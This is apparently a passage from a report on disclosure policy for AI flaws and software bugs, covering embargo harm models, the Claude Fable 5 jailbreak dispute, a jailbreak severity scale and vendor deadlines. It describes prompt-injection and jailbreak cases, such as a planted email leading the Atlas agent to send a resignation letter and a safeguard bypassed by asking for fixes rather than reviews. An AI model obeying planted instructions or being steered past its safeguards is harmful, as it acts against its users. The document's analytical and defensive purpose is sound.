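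Bargury proposed treating prompt injections like malware. Nobody reports each new virus privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, since a general-purpose computer will always be able to run harmful programs. Security companies instead share what they find as soon as possible so that others can look for it. Bargury would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which vendors can fix. By that rule, Aim Security was right to report EchoLeak privately, because Microsoft could close the route through Teams. A new wording that hijacks Copilot without revealing a new route would not need an embargo.

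The comparison with malware is imperfect because a published prompt is the attack itself, while security companies usually share a virus's hash, a short fingerprint that helps others recognise the file but can't infect anyone. Sharing a prompt's hash instead would be nearly useless, since changing one word of the prompt changes the hash. Criminals are also already using most of the malware whose hashes are shared, but they may not know about a researcher's new prompt. Bargury's argument therefore works best for injections that attackers have already used.

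### What a private report can still achieve

Even if attackers can eventually find their own exploits, published ones save them work. Kurakin and colleagues gave attacking agents a collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, then had the agents attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the strategies, the weaker of two agents broke 27 percent of scenarios within 150 queries, up from 9 percent, while the stronger broke 66 percent, up from 65. If human attackers are similar, this suggests that a new exploit helps amateurs much more than experts, who are better at finding their own.

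Vendors can also use a report to make attacks rarer, though this takes time. In December 2025, OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of injections against Atlas. The company trained a new version of the agent against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the update before describing the work. An outside researcher who posted such an attack immediately would have exposed users until the update was released.

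How long an embargo needs to be depends on whether a few examples are enough to block a class of jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say, or fixes need long-term work, as Google says. If Google is right, 90 days of secrecy would achieve little, and an embargo long enough for the fix would keep customers uninformed for years.

Both positions have some support, partly because they concern different goals. Anthropic's quick retraining of its weapons classifier sharply reduced the success of later attacks in one collection, which is the kind of improvement Barton-Cooper and Gleave have in mind. But Nasr and colleagues found that models trained against known attacks failed once the attacker adapted to them. A few examples can therefore be enough to block most attacks of a familiar kind but not to fix the weakness. Google's point is a poor reason to refuse reports, since a company can block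 familiar attacks quickly while it continues the slower work of fixing the weakness.

### Harm when no patch is coming

The earlier calculation of what a deadline does to total harm assumed that a patch would eventually end the damage. Without a patch, the harm continues for as long as people use the product. Suppose again that a secret flaw does 1 unit of harm a day. If the finder publishes on day *D*, the daily harm then becomes *h*, and people use the product for *T* days,

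total harm = D + h × (T − D)

Each day of waiting, whether day 90 or any other, adds 1 − *h* to the total, which reduces the total if *h* is above 1.

As with a refused report, *h* depends on how many people protect themselves and how much publication helps attackers. If 70 percent protect themselves, *h* is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 when publication makes attacks twice as damaging and 10 × 0.3 = 3 when it makes them ten times as damaging. The table uses these invented figures to give totals for one year.

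| Case | Publish at once | Publish on day 90 | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication lowers daily harm to 0.6 | 219 | 255 | 365 |
| Publication raises daily harm to 3 | 1,095 | 915 | 365 |
| Raises it to 3, but a mitigation on day 60 removes 80 percent of all harm | 363 | 231 | 121 |
| Raises it to 3, and someone else publishes on day 30 | 1,095 | 1,035 | 1,035 |

When publication lowers daily harm to 0.6, any wait hurts users, and a 90-day wait adds 36 units of harm. When publication raises daily harm to 3, a 90-day wait avoids 180 units, but daily harm still rises to 3 afterward. The reason for staying silent on day 89 applies equally on day 90, so a deadline in this case only postpones the damage unless something useful happens before it.

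A partial mitigation can be that useful event. If it removes 80 percent of the harm from day 60, publishing on day 90 brings the year's total to 231, compared with 915 without the mitigation. If the vendor only blocks the reported wording and removes 10 percent, the total is still about 830. The finder therefore needs to know how well the vendor's change stops reworded attacks before treating it as a reason to publish.

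Never publishing looks best in the third row, but only if the vendor would have made the change anyway. If the vendor acts only because it faces a publication date, the fair comparison is 231 with the deadline against 365 with permanent silence. Pressure doesn't always work, since OpenAI delayed for a long time over ChatGPT's image leak even after the details were public.

Rediscovery makes waiting less valuable. If someone else publishes the attack on day 30, the finder's silence after that protects nobody. More generally, if there is an independent chance *q* each day that someone else will publish, the average number of days a planned embargo of *D* days keeps the attack secret is

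days of secrecy = (1 − (1 − q)ᴰ) / q

If secrecy has a 2 percent chance of ending each day, also an invented figure, a 90-day embargo provides about 42 days of secrecy on average. Only about 30 percent of such embargoes would last until a mitigation on day 60. Criminals who find the attack and keep quiet are worse for users, because the secret harm rises above 1 while nobody knows to take precautions.

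If attackers find a different exploit that works equally well, the effect is much the same as if they had rediscovered the withheld one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successful injections accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of new ones. When attackers have so many substitutes, withholding one prompt protects few people, and publishing it does less harm than its novelty suggests.

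### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

These estimates are hard to make in a real case because people may disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers meant to block dangerous help with hacking. A small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained harmful material on hacking and chemistry. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, the company said the technique had not got past its classifiers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5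 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, still treated the bypass as real.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

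0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* attributes the order to Pliny's viral post. Anthropic attributes it to a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic reviewed that report with the government and Amazon, so its account is more likely to be right.

Katie Moussouris also read the report, at Anthropic's request and without pay. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she said Fable had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and that people had then done some further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended" for defence. Finding and fixing a bug are closely related, so a safeguard that allows only fixing will often be easy to get around.

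Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. It ran those comparisons itself and had a strong interest in the finding looking minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws, not the exploit code. But Moussouris's assessment supports the statement's main point, that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have.

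Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*; Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The fix was fast but covered only one narrow technique. 0DIN, which makes a scanner for jailbreaks, says it already had 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. It had less time to test Fable 5 before the shutdown, so the improvement may be smaller than the difference in these counts.

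In this case, Pliny's public post led to an argument that outsiders couldn't settle, while a major product went offline because of a report the public hadn't seen. Anthropic complained that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases of leading models. Governments and vendors had no shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak was.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

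Anthropic published a draft scale in July, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores for four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
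- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to use?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the report's finding would probably score CJS-0. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many hacking tasks.

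Publication can raise the rating by making a technique easier to obtain, and Anthropic may also raise the level if no mitigation is likely soon. Both rules make sense for deciding how urgently a vendor should respond, but they don't cover when a finder should publish. A vendor could misuse them to argue that the flaws it can't fix should stay secret longest.

The score for going beyond existing tools is more useful to a finder, and it changes over time. Anthropic illustrates the change with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but one that reveals it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it.

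The comparison can also change because rival models improve. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Zhipu AI's open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. If their results are right, publishing a Fable 5 jailbreak that provides only the capabilities GLM-5.3 has is less dangerous than it was in June, even if Anthropic has fixed nothing.

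In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for ordinary software flaws. The system rates what a jailbreak enables, how widely it works and how easily people can use it, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026). A common scale would make disputes like the one over Fable 5 easier to follow, though the forum's members include the companies whose models it would grade.

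### Publishing the danger without the exploit

A finder can disclose the general class of a flaw, the affected product or the possible impact without publishing a working exploit.

| What the finder publishes | How it helps defenders | What attackers gain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of flaw | Developers can check their own products | A type of weakness to look for | Trail of Bits' post on three unnamed agents |
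| Affected product | Customers can limit its access or choose another | A target | Success rates for 13 models from Dziemian and colleagues |
| Impact | Customers can decide what to keep out of its reach | An idea of what an attack could achieve | OpenAI's demonstration against Atlas |
| Working exploit | Testers can reproduce the attack and check mitigations | An attack ready to use or adapt | 95 injections from the same competition |

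OpenAI's demonstration is the kind of vivid example Bargury wants. A user asked the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's boss a resignation letter. People don't need the wording of the malicious email to follow OpenAI's advice, which is to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when possible, check its requests for confirmation and give it narrow tasks.

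In the harm model, leaving out the exploit makes publication less useful to attackers but hardly reduces the number of people who protect themselves, which could lower *h* from 3 to 0.6. A finder can therefore often name the product and describe the impact promptly, even when there is a good case for withholding the exploit. The exceptions are flaws like the planted program in Cursor, where describing the problem reveals the attack, and jailbreaks whose whole method fits in a sentence.

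Dziemian and colleagues divided their results in a similar way. They published success rates by model and a testing kit without most of the attacks. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and sent everything to government AI institutes in the US and Britain. They also released 95 injections that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. This protected customers of the participating companies but left people running Qwen exposed, and nobody can update every downloaded copy of a model.

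Withholding attacks also hinders research. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open-source adaptive attacker they could run, because most researchers keep their code private for fear of misuse. It broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own version broke 6 with just 25 queries to the model. A small developer who tested a product with the public tool could easily conclude that it was safer than it was. Nasr and colleagues said they published their methods to prevent this false sense of security, though they admitted that others could misuse them.

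Attack prompts become much less effective as vendors replace models. Kurakin and colleagues report that injections from the public competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. A researcher could publish the impact early and withhold the exact prompt until the vendor retires the affected model, when others could study it at little risk to users. Withholding would not work as well for a program that generates new prompts, because its owner can run it again on the next model.

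## Disclosure deadlines after AI sped up bug finding, 2025 to 2027

Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines three days apart in November 2026. Both plan to give vendors as little as 30 days instead of the usual 90. AI models now find ordinary software bugs so quickly that neither team expects a reported bug to stay secret for three months. The changes were not a response to prompt injection or jailbreaks. Some of the people who write the patches say they can't work any faster.

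### Evidence that embargoes fail sooner

Himanshu Anand, a firewall security analyst at Cloudflare, argued in 2026 that the 90-day disclosure deadline had stopped making sense. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Anand thinks the deadline rests on four assumptions: the person who finds a bug is probably the only one who has, anyone else will be slow to find it, the vendor has a head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

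In April, Anand reported that an online store let anyone complete a purchase without paying. The company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. With that many reports, others may have found the flaw and kept quiet.

Suppose that each day there is an independent chance *q* that someone else finds a flaw. The chance that it stays secret for *D* days is then

chance of secrecy = (1 − *q*)ᴰ

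| Daily chance of rediscovery | Still secret after 30 days | Still secret after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 91% |
| 1% | 74% | 40% |
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.1% | Practically never |

The length of the embargo matters most in the middle rows. Anand's store is close to the bottom row, where a 30-day embargo would have failed as surely as a 90-day one. A subtle bug in the top row would probably not have been rediscovered during either. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no rate, so it is hard to tell which row is typical.

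With a language model's help, Anand also built a working exploit in 30 minutes from published patches for React, a widely used web framework. The exploit could only knock an application offline, but experienced engineers used to need days for such work.

Anand's third example is a pair of flaws in Linux. A one-hour AI scan found the first, Copy Fail, and Iranian attackers were using it within days of publication. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for the second, Dirty Frag. Others published the flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Kim had already submitted patches in public, so the others may have learned of the flaw from those.

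These cases show that secrecy has become less reliable and that publishing before a patch has become more dangerous. If attackers can use a flaw within a day of reading about it, a vendor that misses a 30-day deadline by two weeks leaves its users badly exposed. Anand's evidence therefore supports patching sooner more than it supports publishing sooner, since a shorter deadline helps only if it makes the vendor patch faster.

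### Madhavapeddy's ten minutes

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, believes attackers may not need a patch. In August 2026 he was fixing a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. The flaw let a specially written web address make a server return files from outside the folder it was meant to share. Madhavapeddy (2026) writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that he posted the fix publicly so that colleagues could review it, and about ten minutes later his own website was receiving requests that attempted the same attack.

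Scanners routinely try such addresses on all kinds of websites, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's results with AI agents are more worrying. Before he studied the fix, he asked agents to look for mistakes in how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related flaws. His agent then wrote an exploit in under a minute.

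Madhavapeddy had told the agent which code to read and what kind of mistake to look for, which is more detail than most rumours contain. He also cites an older experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 known flaws. It succeeded with 13 when it had their CVE descriptions and one when it didn't. Models have improved a lot since then, but the gap shows how much a short description can help.

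According to another figure he cites, attackers now begin exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch, compared with about 63 days after it in 2018 and 2019. The average covers only exploited flaws, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit most reported bugs before a patch is available.

### Why maintainers can't simply work faster

Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, receive a large share of the new reports. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. Willison (2026) quotes Craig-Wood's estimate that about three quarters of them contained something worth looking at. GitHub used to assign a CVE identifier to his advisories in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks, which could use up nearly all of a 30-day deadline.

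In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, told a security mailing list that he was tempted to stop keeping embargoes for bugs found with AI because he assumed anyone else could find them just as easily. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that this depends on how much the bug cost to find. A small model on a desktop computer might find one bug, while finding another might take Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Dahlman added that dropping the embargo would interrupt maintainers more often and slow them down without getting anything fixed.

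Dahlman's distinction between cheap and expensive bugs seems right, but expensive bugs soon become cheap. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to five months earlier, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which promotes safe harbor for researchers. If only the best model can find a bug today, many attackers might therefore need more than 90 days to find it, unless they can use that model too.

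A 30-day deadline could expire before patches are ready, as a case from PHP, the language behind much of the web, shows. Researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find flaws that let an attacker without an account run code on WordPress and Drupal sites. They reported the flaws on 24 August 2026. In the intended timeline that Willison reproduces, PHP acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patches on 21 October, 58 days after the report. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 23 September, two days after the acknowledgement and four weeks before the patches. A 14-day extension would have moved it to 7 October, still two weeks before the patches.

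The harm model from the 2015 dispute can be adjusted for this. Suppose rediscovery has raised the harm from a secret flaw to 3 units a day, while a public, unpatched one still does 10. Waiting for the patch on day 58 costs 3 × 58 = 174 units. If the finder publishes on day 30 and the patch arrives on day *p*, the total is

harm = 90 + 10 × (*p* − 30)

This is below 174 only if the patch comes out by day 38. With these invented figures, the shorter deadline would have helped users only if it had led PHP to release the patch about 20 days sooner. That is possible, since nearly half of the 58 days passed before anyone acknowledged the reports.

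### Google's early notices and fixed publication day

Project Zero's first response to slow patching was to announce each report within a week, without changing the deadline. The announcements, which began on 29 July 2025, name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the day the deadline expires. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change, partly because Google is not a neutral party when it publicises problems in other companies' products.

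Madhavapeddy's experience raises the question of whether such a notice could itself help attackers. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a notice about a product as large as Windows, because they already assume it has unfixed bugs. A notice about a small library would narrow their search considerably, even without revealing the kind of mistake. An early notice would be most useful for a hosted service, because it would create a public record of a flaw that the vendor might otherwise fix without telling anyone. Customers who knew that someone had reported a problem in Copilot's logs could at least have asked Microsoft about it.

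Project Zero went much further on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several bugs a week in products where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over whether each bug is fixed or deserves a grace period. She also argues that the 30 days for installing a patch no longer serve their purpose, because attackers can work out a bug from its patch almost immediately.

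Under the new rule, called Full X, Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw *X* days after the report, whether the vendor patched it early, late or not at all. *X* is 90 for now, drops to 60 on 2 February 2027 and is due to drop to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team still publishes after seven days if attackers are using the flaw, and earlier than planned if the vendor asks. It has made five exceptions in 12 years.

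The table gives the number of days from the patch to publication under each rule. A negative number means the details are published before the patch.

| Vendor's patch | Old 90+30 rule | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Day 47 | 30 | 43 | 13 | −17 |
| Day 85 | 30 | 5 | −25 | −55 |

A vendor that patches sooner now gives its users more time to update. Under the old rule, users got the same 30 days whether the vendor patched on day 20 or day 85. A very similar incentive had little effect in Project Zero's 2020 trial, but the lower values of *X* put far more pressure on vendors. At their average speeds from 2019 to 2021, Linux developers would meet a 30-day deadline, but Google, Apple and Microsoft would not. AI tools may have made patching faster by 2028, and the team has allowed more than a year to see whether they do.

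A full 90-day wait before publishing details suits hosted services less well than software that users must update themselves. If an AI vendor repairs its servers on day 20, customers have nothing to install, but the details stay private until day 90 unless the vendor agrees to earlier publication. Until then, customers can't check whether the flaw affected them.

### Anthropic's 30 days and OpenAI's open-ended wait

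Anthropic's new deadlines apply to bugs its researchers and models find in other people's software, mostly open-source projects. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90 for all of them. It says it is shortening the deadlines because models can now help write fixes and because different models are increasingly likely to find the same bug.

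Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days. The deadline for flaws that attackers are exploiting is seven days, with a possible seven more. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. In the PHP case, that would have happened almost two weeks before the acknowledgement. Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a bug is, so a maintainer who downgrades one from high to medium gains 15 days.

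Some flaws can't be fixed within a month. Anthropic promises to agree on a timeline with the vendor when a flaw affects critical infrastructure, which is hard to update, or requires changes to a technical standard.

Anthropic also disagrees with Project Zero about when to publish details after a patch. It will wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full technical details, to give people time to update. Silvanovich thinks such a wait creates a false sense of secrecy. Her argument is strongest for open-source software, where anyone can read the change to the code and where Anthropic reports most of its bugs. The wait may still hold back attackers who can't or don't bother to analyse patches, but it probably delays attacks less than it did in 2021.

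OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it said it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take maintainers longer to resolve. It therefore left its disclosure timelines open-ended by default, which it called a developer-friendly choice.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it can publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or isn't acting diligently, or if the public interest requires it. This gives careful maintainers as much time as the work needs, but slow maintainers can ignore the threat of publication more easily than Project Zero's fixed deadlines because it has no date.

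### What Anthropic's dashboard shows

Anthropic publishes running totals of the bugs its models find. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 bugs to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, or about 12 percent of those reported.

That figure is much lower than the roughly 85 percent of Project Zero's reported bugs that vendors have fixed within 90 days, but the two aren't comparable. Some of Anthropic's reports were only days old on 2 November. Maintainers had received 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. But even if every patched flaw had come from the 1,862 reports that outside security firms had checked, maintainers would have patched only 34 percent of those. Anthropic describes patches as a lagging measure because they take a long time to write.

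Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck questioned in June whether Anthropic was keeping to its 90-day deadline. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he counted 27 fixed findings in the public ledger and 10 that had passed the deadline without publication. He called another 168 findings, due within a month, the real test of the policy.

In November, while shortening its disclosure deadline, Anthropic extended the old one for some critical and high-severity flaws. Its announcement said these flaws were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, but not how many there were. Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days, so the earliest any of these flaws can become public is about 120 days after it was reported.

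Publishing a large batch of unpatched flaws in widely used software would help attackers and hurt maintainers who were already overwhelmed. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly, according to *Policy Pulse*. But if a finder doesn't enforce a deadline, the next vendor has less reason to take it seriously. With a 30-day deadline, finders will much more often have to choose between publishing unpatched flaws and letting the deadline pass.

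Garrity also found the policy confusing. It says that Anthropic aims to publish at the deadline or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, but elsewhere says that Anthropic will normally wait weeks after a patch. The 2027 version keeps both statements but shortens the periods. They are compatible if Anthropic means to announce a flaw first and explain it fully later, but the policy should make its meaning clear to maintainers.

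Bugs that Anthropic hasn't reported are a larger problem, because they have no deadline until it sends a report. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, about 4,100 more than the number of checked findings that had reached maintainers. Some of those 4,100 may be duplicates or bugs that maintainers won't want to fix, and Anthropic says the rest are waiting because of limited capacity. Nobody has reviewed thousands of other candidates. The number of unreported candidates grew from about 21,400 at the time of Garrity's count to 32,900 in November.

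If other models are likely to find the same bugs, these bugs are at risk of being exploited while they wait to be reported, and no deadline applies to them. Reporting them all at once would only move the queue to the maintainers. Anthropic tries to shorten the queue by including a suggested patch with its reports where possible. This does more to ease the shortage Dahlman describes than an earlier publication date can.

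### Rules for other people's software and for their own

AI companies ask for more patience from people who report flaws to them than they offer to others.

| | When it reports a flaw in someone else's software | When someone reports a flaw in its products |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes after 30 or 45 days from 2027, with exceptions | Public bounty asks for silence until Anthropic gives written permission, with no time limit |
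| OpenAI | Usually waits for consent, but may publish if the vendor is unresponsive or careless | Bounty requires OpenAI's authorisation to publish |
| Google | Project Zero publishes after 90 days, then 60, then 30 | Project Zero holds Google's products to the same deadline |

Google is the most consistent of the three, at least for conventional bugs. OpenAI reserves the right to publish when a vendor fails to act, but its bounty rule didn't give researchers the same right. Under its outbound policy, OpenAI also generally won't take part in bug bounties, so it avoids accepting terms like the ones it sets for others.

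One reason to treat AI products differently is that users of a hosted service have no patch to install, so publication isn't needed to hurry them. But this also removes the most common reason for delay, which is that users need time to install a patch. Anthropic offers open-source maintainers 30 days, though they have to release a new version and wait for thousands of organisations to adopt it. Anthropic should need no longer than that for an ordinary bug on its own servers.

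Another reason is that some AI flaws can't be fixed, so a deadline would release a working attack with no patch to follow. This is a serious objection to a rigid deadline for jailbreaks and prompt injections, but it doesn't explain the rules in Anthropic's public bounty or OpenAI's original security bounty, neither of which covers jailbreaks. Both companies control publication of the flaws they are best able to fix. A deadline can also allow for slow repairs, as Anthropic's outbound policy does with a default date and a negotiated exception.

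A better argument for allowing more than 30 days is that bugs in a hosted service may take longer for others to rediscover, because its code is private, while anyone can point a model at open-source code. That could justify a longer deadline for a flaw deep inside a vendor's servers. It is less convincing for flaws that someone can find by typing into a chat window, such as the Copilot logging gap, which two researchers found separately.

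None of these reasons supports an indefinite wait. Anthropic could offer outside researchers the same 30 and 45 days, with the same extensions, and still withhold prompts that would remain dangerous after a fix.

### Government guidance and the Cyber Resilience Act

The July 2026 guide from CISA and its four partner agencies advises suppliers to set time frames for both repair and disclosure but doesn't specify how long they should be. A time frame may be a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation. The guide also advises suppliers to avoid blanket restrictions on disclosure, such as non-disclosure agreements, and to check that any outside bounty platform they use doesn't impose them.

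The guide covers online service providers as well as software makers, so it applies to companies that host AI products, though it has no special rules for AI. It also works better than Project Zero's deadline for flaws that remain unfixed, because it counts added security controls as a possible remedy and has the two sides agree on a publication date once mitigations are ready. A vendor could follow it for a prompt injection without claiming a complete fix. Anthropic's public bounty, which has no time limit, and the NDAs in OpenAI's biological bounties both fall short of the guide. Neither company faces a penalty, because the guide is only advice.

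The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed binding reporting deadlines on manufacturers since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. It must also inform affected users.

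These reporting deadlines are much shorter than any disclosure deadline, but they govern what a company tells the authorities and its users, not when a researcher may publish. Only real attacks trigger them, not a researcher's demonstration of a prompt injection, however serious, so a flaw with no known victims, like CoSnitch, could still go unreported for months.

Whether the Act covers a hosted AI product depends on how the company supplies it. The law applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software and devices sold in the EU, plus any remote processing that the maker provides and the product can't work without. A coding agent that developers install is covered, and the servers behind a vendor's own phone app probably are too. Coverage is less clear for a chatbot that people can reach only through a website, even if it runs the same model on the same servers as the app.
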